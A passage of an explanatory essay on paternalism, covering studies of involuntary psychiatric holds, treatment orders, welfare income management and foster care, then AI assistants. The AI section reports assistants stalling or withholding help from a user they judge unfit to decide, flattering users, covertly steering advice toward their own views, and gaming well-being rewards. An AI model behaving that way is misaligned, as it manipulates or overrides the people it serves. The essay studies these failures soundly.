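Admission therefore nearly doubled the risk of both harms it is supposed to prevent. The intervals are wide, so the true effects could be much smaller or larger. The paper also says, misleadingly, that charges rise by 2.6 points when a doctor's tendency to admit rises by 10 points. The 2.6 points is the effect of being admitted, and the paper's estimates imply that a 10-point rise in that tendency raises charges by only about 0.2 points.

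The result for violent crime is firmer than the one for deaths. Emanuel and colleagues repeated their analysis in many ways and found an increase in charges every time, though sometimes with weaker statistical support. Under two other measures of how strict each doctor was, the increase in deaths shrank to about half a point and was no longer statistically significant. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a manual for studies of this kind, recommends one of these measures for avoiding bias when there are many decision-makers. Admission may well have raised deaths by less than the main estimate, but neither of these two analyses gives any sign that it reduced them.

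For these patients, the expected benefit in the earlier test, (*q* − *p*) × *B*, seems to be negative when measured by deaths and violent charges. If so, admission would not be worthwhile even if they lost nothing by having someone else decide.

### Why admission might do harm

Many employers treat several days' unexplained absence as a resignation, and patients rarely get the chance to ring work before they are admitted. Employment records were available for a little under half of the sample. Among these people, admission reduced earnings by $1,128 in the following quarter. Workers in the sample had been earning about $6,065 a quarter. The loss was similar in the next quarter, but later estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. People held for five days or less showed no clear loss, so longer stays probably caused most of the overall loss.

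The evidence about housing is weaker. Among people who had not used a homeless shelter in the previous year, admission raised the share who used one within a month by 1.5 percentage points, from about 1.2%. This result would not pass the usual test of statistical significance, but it is plausible. Relatives may not want someone back after a doctor has officially declared them dangerous, and a person who has lost a job may be unable to pay the rent.

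Emanuel and colleagues looked for benefits that might offset these losses, but admission did not detectably increase outpatient visits or the number of days for which patients had collected their antipsychotic medicine. The increase in deaths built up over several months after release and was clearest among people with no diagnosis of drug problems. Both findings count against one explanation the researchers considered, that a few days without drugs lowered patients' tolerance, so that their usual dose killed them.

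Nobody knows how much of the harm came from lost work or housing. Patients may also have come to distrust doctors, or the relatives who had called the hotline. Emanuel and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the assessment from that of the hospital stay by using the fact that some hotline officials send far more people for assessment than others. The results were too imprecise to help much.

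Fear of blame may explain some of the admissions. In *Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds*, the psychiatrist Awais Aftab argues that doctors often admit people to protect themselves. A doctor may face a lawsuit if a patient they send home dies the next day, but nobody will hold them responsible if a patient they admit loses their job and kills themselves three months later. This fear had a recent cause in Pittsburgh, where in 2012 a mentally ill man whom medical staff had considered sending for assessment shot two people dead at a psychiatric hospital.

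### Does the Pittsburgh result hold up?

The writer Freddie deBoer, who credits a hospital stay with saving his own life, called for the study's retraction. His article *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky* points out that the admitted patients had higher rates of serious mental illness than those sent home, which could explain why they did worse. That would be a serious problem in a simple comparison, but the study compares patients by the doctor they happened to see, and each doctor's patients include both the very ill and the less ill. DeBoer also describes judgement-call cases as patients about whom two doctors disagreed, but only one doctor decided each case.

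His doubts about whether chance decides which doctor a patient sees are more relevant. A triage nurse might send the hardest cases to the strictest doctor, or a doctor might time a lunch break to avoid a patient. In Aftab's *Q&A with Pim Welle on the New York Fed Staff Report*, Welle answers that the claim of random assignment applies only within a given shift, and only to people having their first assessment. Patients' recorded characteristics, such as earlier criminal charges and the reason for the referral, strongly predicted whether they went into hospital, but did not predict how strict a doctor they got. Staff could still have steered patients by something nobody recorded, but this is less likely because it would have to be unrelated to everything in the county's unusually detailed files.

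DeBoer also doubts that doctors matter only through the decision to admit. Other doctors look after patients on the ward, so a strict doctor has little influence once a patient is there. But a lenient doctor may be better at calming people down or finding them a clinic, and no statistical test can rule this out. If lenient doctors are better doctors, some of the apparent harm of admission comes from missing out on their better care. Patients would still have been better off seeing a lenient doctor, but strict doctors might not get the same results just by admitting fewer people.

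Doctors may also be strict about different things, such as suicidal talk or aggression. Welle says doctors' tendencies were fairly consistent across groups of patients. In the paper, the relationships across groups are all positive but modest, perhaps because the average doctor assessed only about 39 patients in the sample, too few to measure a tendency precisely within a subgroup. When Emanuel and colleagues measured strictness separately for patients who had attempted suicide and for the rest, the results were similar.

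The result may not apply elsewhere. A reader of *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), the researchers' summary on Liberty Street Economics, suspected that the result was peculiar to one county's programme. The researchers agreed that effects almost certainly vary between programmes. In Pennsylvania a single emergency doctor of any speciality can order the hold, whereas in North Carolina two doctors must agree. Welle hopes the study will be repeated in other places.

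### The clear-cut cases

The result covers only judgement-call cases, which were fewer than half of the people in the study. Hospitalisation may well have saved the life of a patient whom every doctor would admit. In *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy warn against concluding that all involuntary hospitalisations do more harm than good. Researchers can't use this method to estimate what would happen if a county abolished involuntary hospitalisation, because there is no comparable group of clear-cut patients whom doctors sent home.

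Some indirect evidence fits the idea that hospitals help people in immediate danger more than people about whom doctors could reasonably disagree. *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization*, a review, describes a study of American veterans in which hospital care was associated with a lower risk of another suicide attempt over the next year if the patient had made an attempt within the past day. It was not associated with a lower risk for people who had made an attempt two to seven days earlier, or who had only thought about it. The study was not specifically about compulsory admission, and patients were not randomly assigned to treatment.

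Who falls in the judgement-call group also depends on how many people a system already admits. In a county that admits 78% of those assessed, the borderline patient may be only moderately ill. If a place admits only 20%, its borderline patient is probably much sicker and may have more to gain from admission. The Pittsburgh result is therefore a stronger reason to admit fewer people in Pittsburgh than in a place that already admits few.

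Aftab concludes from the study that doctors should send a patient home if some of their colleagues would. He says clinicians usually learn the opposite, which is to admit when in doubt. A doctor could apply Aftab's rule by asking a colleague, but it would still be wrong for some patients because the study found an average effect.

### Compulsory treatment outside hospital

MindSite News' *In Pittsburgh, Involuntary Psych Hospitalizations Do More Harm Than Good* (2025) reports that Allegheny County officials were considering court-ordered outpatient treatment, partly in response to the poor results of compulsory admission. Such orders compel people to accept treatment while they live at home. This milder compulsion is easier to test than admission, and researchers have run randomised trials of it.

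The largest trial is OCTET, which Tom Burns and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2013. It tested community treatment orders, which England and Wales had introduced in 2008. A patient under an order leaves hospital on conditions such as keeping appointments and taking medicine. The psychiatrist can recall a patient who relapses or breaks certain conditions, but staff can't forcibly medicate a patient at home who has capacity and refuses. Supporters hoped the orders would help "revolving-door" patients, who get better in hospital, stop their medicine at home and soon have to come back.

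Burns and colleagues randomly assigned 336 patients with psychosis to leave hospital either on a community treatment order or on an older arrangement called Section 17 leave. This also lets the hospital recall patients, but psychiatrists generally use it for short periods. Three patients dropped out of the analysis at the start. The remaining patients spent very different lengths of time under compulsion:

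| | Community treatment order | Section 17 leave |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 166 | 167 |
| Median time under initial compulsion outside hospital | 183 days | 8 days |
| Readmitted within 12 months | 59 (36%) | 60 (36%) |

About six extra months of compulsion did not change the share of patients readmitted to hospital. Burns, who had earlier supported the orders, concluded that the trial did not justify restricting patients' liberty in this way. A three-year follow-up also found no benefit.

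Critics, including the psychiatrist David Curtis, replied that the trial did not show that the orders were ineffective. Both groups left hospital under some compulsion, so OCTET compared more compulsion with less. Some patients in each group later moved to the other arrangement, which would have blurred any difference. Psychiatrists were also unlikely to enter patients they were sure needed an order, and patients had to be able to consent. The results therefore apply mainly to people whose doctors were willing to leave the decision to chance, a limitation much like that of the Pittsburgh study.

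The relative risk of readmission was 1.0, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.75 to 1.33. If 36% of patients are readmitted without an order, the rate with one could be anywhere from about 27% to 48%, and a fall to 27% would be worth having. Readmission is also an ambiguous outcome, because a team that watches a patient closely may readmit him sooner and prevent something worse.

Two smaller American trials, in North Carolina and New York, avoided one of these problems by comparing court orders with voluntary care. A 2017 Cochrane review by Steve Kisely, Leslie Campbell and Richard O'Reilly combined them with OCTET, 749 people in total, and found no clear difference in readmissions, social functioning or quality of life. In the North Carolina trial, people under orders were about half as likely to become victims of crime. That is a benefit if the result is right, but it comes from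 one trial.

The North Carolina trial also shows how easily selection bias can return after randomization. Marvin Swartz and colleagues found no significant difference in readmissions between the randomized groups. They then found that people whose orders had lasted six months or more had about 57% fewer readmissions than the comparison group, a figure that supporters of compulsion often cite. But courts decided whose orders to renew, and the people they selected may have differed in ways that also affected their risk of readmission. Longer orders might reduce readmissions, but that comparison can't establish that they do.

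Together, the trials make it unlikely that these orders greatly reduce hospital stays for the average patient who receives decent care anyway. The orders may still have a modest benefit, or a larger one in patients whom psychiatrists would not risk entering in a trial. Some services try to avoid compulsion through advance planning, in which patients say, while they are well, what treatment they would accept in a crisis.

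### Controlling how people spend their benefits

Psychiatrists decide about one patient at a time, but in 2007 the Australian government imposed "income management" on whole Aboriginal communities in the Northern Territory, after an inquiry had reported widespread child sexual abuse. Welfare recipients there had to spend at least half of their regular payments on essentials such as food, rent and clothing, and could not use that money for alcohol, tobacco, gambling or pornography. The rule applied even to people who already spent their money carefully. The government suspended part of its law against racial discrimination to impose it.

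The restrictions reached different communities at different times between September 2007 and October 2008, which created a natural experiment. Mary-Alice Doyle, Stefanie Schurer and Sven Silburn compared babies whose mothers were under the policy during pregnancy with babies born in communities it had not yet reached. If the order of the rollout was unrelated to existing trends in birthweight, differences between these babies should reflect the policy.

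The researchers' 2020 working paper reported that the policy reduced birthweight by 95 grams on average. For comparison, smoking during pregnancy typically lowers birthweight by about 200 grams. *Unintended consequences of welfare reform*, the version published in the *Journal of Health Economics* in 2022, also reported a reduction. Babies should have been heavier if their mothers had bought more food and less alcohol and tobacco.

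Deborah Cobb-Clark, Nathan Kettlewell, Schurer and Silburn used the same rollout to study school attendance. Attendance fell by nearly 5% on average in the first five months after income management began in a community. It later returned to its earlier level but never exceeded it, although the government had hoped that children who were better fed and cared for would go to school more.

The researchers could not tell whether the harm came from the restrictions or from the way officials introduced them. At first, people had to arrange with officials or particular shops how to use the controlled half of their money, and a card that worked in many shops arrived only in September 2008. Some families may have been unable to use their money when they needed it, and arguments about it may have disrupted life at home. The fall in attendance was temporary, which fits this explanation well. If the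 rollout was the cause, a competent one might have done no harm, but it would not necessarily have done any good, since attendance didn't improve even after the early confusion had passed.

The government had introduced other measures in the same communities, including alcohol restrictions and more police. The researchers used differences in timing to separate the effects of these measures from those of income management. This method is reasonable, but less reliable than randomly choosing the order in which communities started income management.

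In 2010 the government replaced the scheme with one covering the whole Northern Territory and no longer formally restricted to Aboriginal communities. An official evaluation by Rob Bray and colleagues in 2014 found no substantial evidence that the new scheme had changed people's behaviour as intended. They thought it had made many people more dependent on the welfare system instead of building their ability to manage. This resembles Avorn and Langer's finding with jigsaw puzzles, on a much larger scale, but the evaluation did not use random assignment.

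### Foster care in Illinois and Michigan

Critics of compulsion have a harder case to make in child protection, because young children can't look after themselves and may need protection from their own parents. Many agencies assign investigators in rotation, and some investigators remove children more readily than others, so researchers now often have a comparison group, which the inquiries into the removal of Indigenous children lacked.

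The economist Joseph Doyle used this rotation to study school-age children in Illinois whose families came under investigation from 1990 onwards. In a 2007 paper, he found that children in judgement-call cases tended to do better if they stayed at home. Those who went into foster care had higher rates of juvenile delinquency and teenage motherhood, and lower earnings. In a 2008 paper, he found that foster care made such children two to three times as likely to enter the criminal justice system as adults. The estimates were imprecise, and Doyle stressed that they did not apply to children in such obvious danger that any investigator would have removed them.

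Max Gross and E. Jason Baron used the same method in Michigan, with children investigated mostly in the 2010s, and came to the opposite conclusion. In *Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains* (2022), they found that foster care roughly halved the chance of another report of abuse or neglect for children in judgement-call cases. It also raised their school attendance by about 6% and their mathematics scores by about a third of a standard deviation. In a separate paper, they found that foster care made these children less likely to be arrested or imprisoned as adults. A difference in the outcomes studied therefore can't fully explain the disagreement with Doyle.

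The results may differ because foster care itself differed. Children in Illinois often stayed in care for years, while most in Michigan went back to their parents within a year or two. The gains in Michigan appeared mainly after the children had gone home, and Gross and Baron think the parents had changed in the meantime. Courts usually require parents to take steps such as attending drug treatment or parenting classes before they can get their children back, and agencies help arrange these. If they are right, much of the benefit to the children came from giving their parents help and a strong reason to accept it.

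The borderline cases may also have differed between the two states. Illinois had one of the highest rates of foster care in the United States in the mid-1990s, so its borderline cases probably included many children who were fairly safe at home. Michigan removed only a small share of the children it investigated, so a borderline case there was probably more dangerous. Whether each state's investigators made the same kind of mistake as Pittsburgh's doctors could then have depended only on how worrying a family had to be before they removed a child.

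These explanations are hard to separate because the two studies differ in place, period, length of stay and type of case. Anthony Bald, Eric Chyn, Justine Hastings and Margarita Machelett studied children in Rhode Island who were investigated before the age of six. Removal improved girls' test scores and made them less likely to repeat a school year, but had no detectable effect on boys. The researchers could not trace this difference to the children's original homes or their placements. It would be unwise to treat either the Illinois or the Michigan result as the effect of foster care in general.

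### What people would have had without compulsion

Each of these results depends on what would have happened to people otherwise. In OCTET, both groups had a mental health team looking after them, so a longer order could add little except pressure. In Pittsburgh, people who were sent home and people who were hospitalized usually got the same referral to outpatient care, but those who were hospitalized had also been away from work. In Michigan, foster children lived in a different home for a time and often returned to parents who were managing better. Income management gave families no extra money and restricted how they could spend what they had.

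Compulsion may therefore help when it gives people something substantial that they would not otherwise have had and that lasts after the compulsion ends. This idea was formed after seeing the results of a handful of programmes, so it needs testing on new ones. It also raises the question of whether the same help would work if people could refuse it. Welle estimates that one ten-day hospital stay in Allegheny County can cost the government as much as six months' rent, but nobody in the study was offered a choice between the two.

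None of the researchers measured *c*, what a person loses because someone else decides. This hardly matters for a programme with no benefit, since any loss makes it harmful on balance, but to judge a programme that works we need to know how large the loss is. In foster care, much of it falls on parents, who may miss years of their child's life so that the child is somewhat safer. We cannot tell from better test scores whether that loss was justified, though most people would accept it if the child had been in serious danger.

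None of this evidence covers the old man's case. Emanuel and colleagues left out everyone aged 65 or over, partly because carers often share in decisions about older patients. Researchers could study moves to nursing homes in the same way wherever a rota assigns old people to social workers and some social workers recommend a move more readily than others. The old man's case would probably be one of the judgement calls.

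## AI assistants that infer what users need

An AI assistant can influence what an old man decides by what it tells him and what it leaves out, even though it can't physically take him to a nursing home. Many people now ask assistants for advice about their jobs, health and marriages. The assistant usually knows only what they have typed, so it has to infer most of what they need.

### Pleasing and steering

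Suppose a nurse tells an AI assistant that she will resign on Friday. She is exhausted, her manager bullies her, and she has enough savings for two months and no other job. She asks for help with her resignation letter.

One assistant calls her brave, writes a fine letter and never mentions the savings. This is sycophancy, because it tells her what she will enjoy hearing. Another decides she is too tired to think clearly, so it describes only what could go wrong, keeps suggesting she wait, and puts off writing the letter. It treats her decision as a symptom, the way the officials who removed children treated parents' objections.

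A rule against either failure can produce the other. If developers forbid an assistant to endorse risky decisions, it will argue with a nurse who has been planning her resignation for a year. If they forbid it to discourage people, it won't raise concerns about her savings. If they forbid it to take sides, it will refuse to answer when she sincerely asks what it thinks.

A sensible response in this case is to mention the savings once and write the letter, so that she gets both the warning and the help. Developers still have to decide how serious a danger must be before the assistant raises it again or refuses to help.

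### What flattery does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 Reddit posts describing disputes in which, according to a vote by readers, the writer was in the wrong. In 51% of these cases, on average, the models answered that the writer was not at fault. The voters may sometimes have been wrong, but they had read the same one-sided accounts as the models.

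In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI assistant. The researchers set some assistants to affirm the user and others not to. People who talked to a sycophantic assistant came away more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They still rated its responses as better and were more willing to use it again. The experiment measured what people intended to do, so it doesn't show whether fewer of them actually apologised.

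In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. By the end, people with the sycophantic assistant were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. The gap between their inclination to ask the assistant and to ask those close to them was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among people with the neutral assistant.

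They were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 compared with 5.70), although they spent just as much time with them. Ibrahim and colleagues think friends seemed less satisfying because the sycophantic assistant made people feel almost as understood as the people in their lives did. The gap was only 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 points for the neutral assistant. This explanation is less certain than the effect, because the researchers did not randomly assign how understood people felt. The effects are also small, and three weeks is too short to show whether friendships suffer.

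In a separate study, 500 people tried all three kinds of assistant without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. A company that trains its assistant on what users like will therefore tend to make it more flattering.

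### Conversations that users regretted

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm in real use. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic when they wrote the paper, and the team analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models classify and summarise the conversations. They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that:

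- the person's beliefs about it are inaccurate;
- the person's value judgements don't reflect his or her own values;
- the person's actions don't fit those values.

A transcript rarely shows what somebody values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. The most common kind of severe potential was for false beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software development (under 1%). When an assistant risked distorting someone's beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with what the person already thought, and seldom by inventing facts.

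Some users asked for the exact wording of a message to a partner or relative, sent it, and came back upset, saying things like "it wasn't me". Signs that users had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations. The true rate is probably higher, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to tell the assistant.

In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. This could mean that people don't notice an assistant taking over, or that they are glad to let it. Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference as harmful in itself. The nurse may not mind an assistant wording her letter, but she may care a great deal about wording a message to her husband herself.

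### Advice that leans towards the assistant's opinion

Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) examine the opposite failure in *Advising or Convincing?*. They gave six models 220 questions with no correct answer, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. First they made each model pick a side. Then, in a new conversation, a user who leaned towards one side asked for help thinking the question through.

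Two other models scored each response from −4 to +4, where a positive score meant that it favoured the side the first model had picked. Let *a* be the score when the user leans the model's way, and *b* the score when the user leans the other way. Then

influence of the model's own side = (*a* + *b*)/2

influence of the user's side = (*a* − *b*)/2

If *a* is 3 and *b* is −3, the model follows the user. If both are 3, it gives users the same advice whatever they think.

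On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Ministral 14B mostly followed the user, while Grok 4.6 leaned towards its own side. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88% of their responses, but when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%. All six could argue either side at nearly full strength when asked to, so the differences between them come from how companies trained them rather than from an inability to set their own side aside. They all pushed their own side much harder on moral dilemmas than on policy.

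Most of this influence was hidden. The models criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of responses when they favoured the other side, but in only 16% when they favoured the same side as the user. An assistant that challenged everyone equally would not show this difference. In 85% of the critical responses, the model never mentioned that it had a view. Pradhan and colleagues could examine the internal activity of three of the models, and could tell from it which side the model had picked. In two of these, they reversed the advice by pushing that activity in the opposite direction.

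Forcing a model to choose may make its opinion look more settled than it is, and the study used only one English template for each kind of request. It also had no real users, so it couldn't measure whether the advice changed anyone's mind. But if an assistant leans toward people keeping their jobs, it could give the nurse a long list of risks that she takes for a neutral summary. Pradhan and colleagues want models to disclose their views. That would help her judge the list, though they cite research in which warning people about a sycophantic system did not reliably reduce its influence.

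### Testing assistants on simulated users

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 AI assistants on six behaviours that the researchers think support human agency, a person's capacity to shape their own future. For each behaviour, one AI model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users. Another scored the assistants' responses, starting at ten points and deducting for faults.

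| Behaviour | What the assistant should do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Ask for crucial missing information | 24.2% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Decline to become, say, the user's boyfriend | 33.0% |
| Encourage learning | Guide a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Defer important decisions | Leave a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Correct misinformation | Point out a false claim unprompted | 39.6% |
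| Avoid value manipulation | Accept the user's unusual values | 42.1% |

In the test on important decisions, the user asks the assistant to make a decision for them, such as whether to quit a job, argues that the assistant should decide, and promises to act on the answer. Assistants typically hesitated and then made a recommendation. Anthropic's models scored highest, averaging 59.5%, and those of xAI, which makes Grok, scored lowest, at 17.8%. But Anthropic's models scored lowest on accepting unusual values, at 25.1%. In that test, the user might care more about palindromes than money, and the assistant loses points for steering them towards money. A general readiness to push back on users could explain both results.

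A high score may not always mean that the assistant respects the user. If the nurse asks for a decision and the assistant declines because it infers that she needs to decide for herself, it has overruled her stated wish. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that people disagree about agency and warn developers not to treat the scores as targets. The 468 people they asked to mark some of the responses agreed only weakly with one another (0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). The scores can also change quickly between models. The score for social boundaries fell from 93.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 12.7% for the later Claude Sonnet 4.

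A simulated user can't resign from a job, regret it, or ask a more obliging assistant the next day. Each test is a single message, so the benchmark would miss effects that take weeks to appear, such as the lower satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found. Real people may also describe their problems less clearly than simulated users do, and leave out whatever embarrasses them.

Simulated users are still an easy way to compare how assistants respond to the same request. To find out whether those responses help people, researchers would have to randomly assign real users either to an assistant that leaves decisions to them or to one that doesn't, then ask them months later how things turned out.

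### Inferring motives from a screen

Some researchers want assistants to work out what people need without waiting for them to explain it. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, built a system that does this from several days of computer use:

1. It takes screenshots as the person types and clicks, and a model turns them into observations, such as which documents the person opened.
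2. Another model groups each day's observations and proposes motives that would explain them. One observation can support several motives.
3. The model then groups these motives across days, to find those that recur.

The second step depends heavily on interpretation. If a researcher spends the morning on administrative tasks and has also volunteered for more duties, the system may infer that she takes on too much. If she has important work unfinished, it may infer that she is procrastinating. She may be doing both, or the tasks may have been due that day.

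The system then uses these motives to choose how to help. One participant was writing a report on AI and social media. An ordinary assistant proposed an outline. The system had inferred that she switched between apps when she felt unsure of her work, so it instead proposed splitting the report into small tasks with scheduled breaks.

Twelve participants judged that such proposals met their underlying needs better than ordinary ones (4.60 compared with 3.84 on a seven-point scale) and were just as useful immediately. In a separate test, nine people rated the inferred motives as much more revealing than plain facts about themselves, and almost as accurate. But people readily accept vague descriptions of their own character. In a 1940s experiment, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same description, and most thought it fitted them well. A stricter test would also ask people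 to rate motives inferred for somebody else.

The system flagged a conflict between one participant's research and his cooking with friends as a problem. "Is my life in disarray because I cook too much?" he wondered. He agreed that the two competed for his time but not that this was bad. The system had accounted for the time cooking took but not for what it was worth to him, a mistake the old man's daughter might also make about his garden. Another participant found that some of the system's conclusions did not fit her because it had observed her only during spring break.

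Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and suggest letting users edit the proposals. The system would also keep getting users' views this way. This matters because the robot in the off-switch game stopped deferring to people once it was confident enough, and a system that has observed someone for a year may be very confident.

### Training for well-being

Developers commonly train assistants by asking people which of two responses they prefer and rewarding the preferred kind. This works well for a summary, which a reader can judge immediately. But a nurse who asks an assistant for advice may not know for months whether the advice was good.

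*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who keeps asking an assistant about a possible partner's ambiguous messages. Telling the user that the other person is probably just busy is kind, but after several weeks of such answers the user may still be avoiding the truth. *Position* proposes that companies offer an opt-in mode that aims at long-term well-being. Companies would follow up with volunteers days or weeks later to measure, for example, regret and progress towards their goals. Users could also choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them.

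In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) base their case on a psychological theory that people have three basic needs: competence, autonomy and relatedness (feeling connected to others). They worry about "social reward hacking", in which an AI system uses social cues to win longer conversations or better ratings at the expense of the user's well-being. Judging an assistant by these needs would reveal some conflicts that ratings don't show. For example, an always-available AI companion may ease someone's loneliness but leave him less able to cope with friends who sometimes disagree with him.

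*Positive Alignment* (2026) is a paper by Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, including researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It compares AI safety research to psychology when that field mostly studied mental illness. An assistant can avoid every harm its developers list and still be of little help to anyone, so they want developers to aim at human flourishing as well. The researchers hope this would prevent some harms, including sycophancy, that developers now tackle one at a time.

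These proposals all rely on consent to answer the charge of paternalism. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose the assistant's mode, hear brief reasons when it disagrees, and overrule it. They admit that defaults and labels would still steer people, and want companies to audit these too. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance", in which people authorise a system to hold them to their own deeper goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. Kirk and colleagues say less about paternalism, but would have an assistant use evidence and rational persuasion to help people change when they seek help. Users can dismiss an adviser of this kind, unlike the AI mother that Hinton proposed.

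Consent works less well when people change their minds. Suppose the nurse chooses the coach in January and tells it that she wants a stable career, then decides in June to resign. If she can easily dismiss the coach, it is hardly paternalistic, but it also can't do much about a bad impulse. Laukkonen and colleagues want models to be able to resist short-term preferences that conflict with a user's stated long-term goals. A coach built this way might hold her to a goal she no longer has. It would have to work out whether she was having a weak moment or had changed her mind, and only she could tell it.

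Longer-term measures can also go wrong. If developers reward an assistant when users report little regret, it can score well either by giving good advice or by persuading users afterwards that they chose well. A model trained only to increase well-being would have the same flaw as the agent in the treatment example, so the right to overrule it has to be a separate rule.

### What developers tell their models

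Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude describes how the company wants the model to behave. Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and also to care about their long-term flourishing. It describes paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection, so Claude can give working code to someone who wants it without teaching them how to write it.

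Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant should point out when a conversation seems to be heading away from the user's long-term goals, and respect the user's position once the user has made it clear. It should not flatter people or pursue an agenda of its own. In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

The nurse would probably get her letter under either document. OpenAI's procedure is easier to check, because an observer can see whether the assistant raised its concern and then complied. Anthropic's approach leaves more to the model's judgement, which may suit unusual cases but makes the outcome harder to predict. Both companies make exceptions for serious danger, such as a risk of suicide.

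These documents describe what the companies want, and the models don't always comply. OpenAI tells its models to have no agenda, but in the study by Pradhan and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra disclosed a view of its own only 9% of the time when it criticised a user's position. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 42% of the time.

### Users in distress and suspected minors

OpenAI has faced complaints about both failures. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it had made the model too flattering. In August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many users complained that the new model was cold. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. Anderson and colleagues blame such swings on giving everyone an assistant with the same default role.

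That same month, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI. Raine, who was 16, had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In September the company began moving conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Some paying users objected that OpenAI was overriding their choice without asking, sometimes because of messages that were merely emotional. OpenAI answered that the switch applied to individual messages and that ChatGPT would name the model in use if asked.

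OpenAI also introduced parental controls, which can alert parents if a teenager seems to be in acute distress. The Raines' lawyer dismissed the company's plans as vague promises. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating whether users are under 18 from signals such as an account's age and usual hours of use. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the restrictions for teenagers, which adults can remove by proving their age. In February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT despite further protests.

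Age prediction restricts some adults even if it is fairly accurate. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are minors, and that the system flags 90 of them but also flags 5% of the 900 adults. It then restricts 45 adults, a third of everyone it flags. Unlike the nurse with an evasive assistant, these adults can appeal, but they have to give up some privacy by submitting a selfie or an identity document.

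The benefits are harder to measure. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to reduce unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. These figures measure how well the responses met the experts' standards, but a better response may not keep someone safe after the conversation ends.

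## Ethical limits on acting for someone's good

A doctor who knows that a treatment will work still has to decide whether to give it to someone who refuses it. Trials can measure the effects of forcing treatment on people, but they can't settle whether it is ethical to do so. Philosophers have proposed several limits on helping people against their will, and two hypothetical cases show how much these limits differ.

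Ruth is 38 and is losing blood after an operation. She will probably die without a transfusion and almost certainly recover with one. She is calm and understands this, but she refuses because she is a Jehovah's Witness and believes God forbids her to take another person's blood.

Walter is 81, has advanced dementia and lives in a nursing home. He has not washed for four days, and his skin is getting sore where his clothes are wet. When a carer starts to undress him for a shower, he shouts and hits her. He can't explain why he objects, and within a minute he forgets what the shower is for. He needs to be clean, but the carer could wash him at another time or in another way.

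### Nozick's side constraints

The term "side constraint" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people's rights limit what anyone may do to them, however much good would result. A hospital that accepted such a constraint would do as much as it could for Ruth, using only the treatments she permits.

This is different from giving autonomy a large weight, which a large enough benefit would outweigh, like the penalty in the treatment example. Even caring about nothing except autonomy would not protect her. If Ruth lives, she may run her own life for another forty years, so one forced transfusion now would preserve thousands of later choices. The two rules are:

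- with a weight *w*, choose the treatment with the highest total of benefit + *w* × autonomy;
- with a side constraint, choose the treatment with the highest benefit among those the patient permits.

Under the second rule, autonomy isn't a quantity to increase, even across different people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes someone who can stop a murderer from killing three people only by killing a fourth. If the aim were to have as few murders as possible, this person should kill the fourth, but Nozick held that they may not.

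Nozick defended these constraints on the grounds that people lead separate lives. It can make sense to suffer a painful operation for better health, because the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit. If a surgeon takes one man's kidney by force to save another, the first man loses a kidney and gets nothing in return. But this argument does little to protect Ruth, since she would both bear the transfusion and get the extra years. Nozick saw that a ban on sacrificing one person for another would not rule out paternalism. He even allowed people to cross some of another person's boundaries without consent if they fully compensated that person, and a doctor might think that forty years of life is ample compensation for the transfusion.

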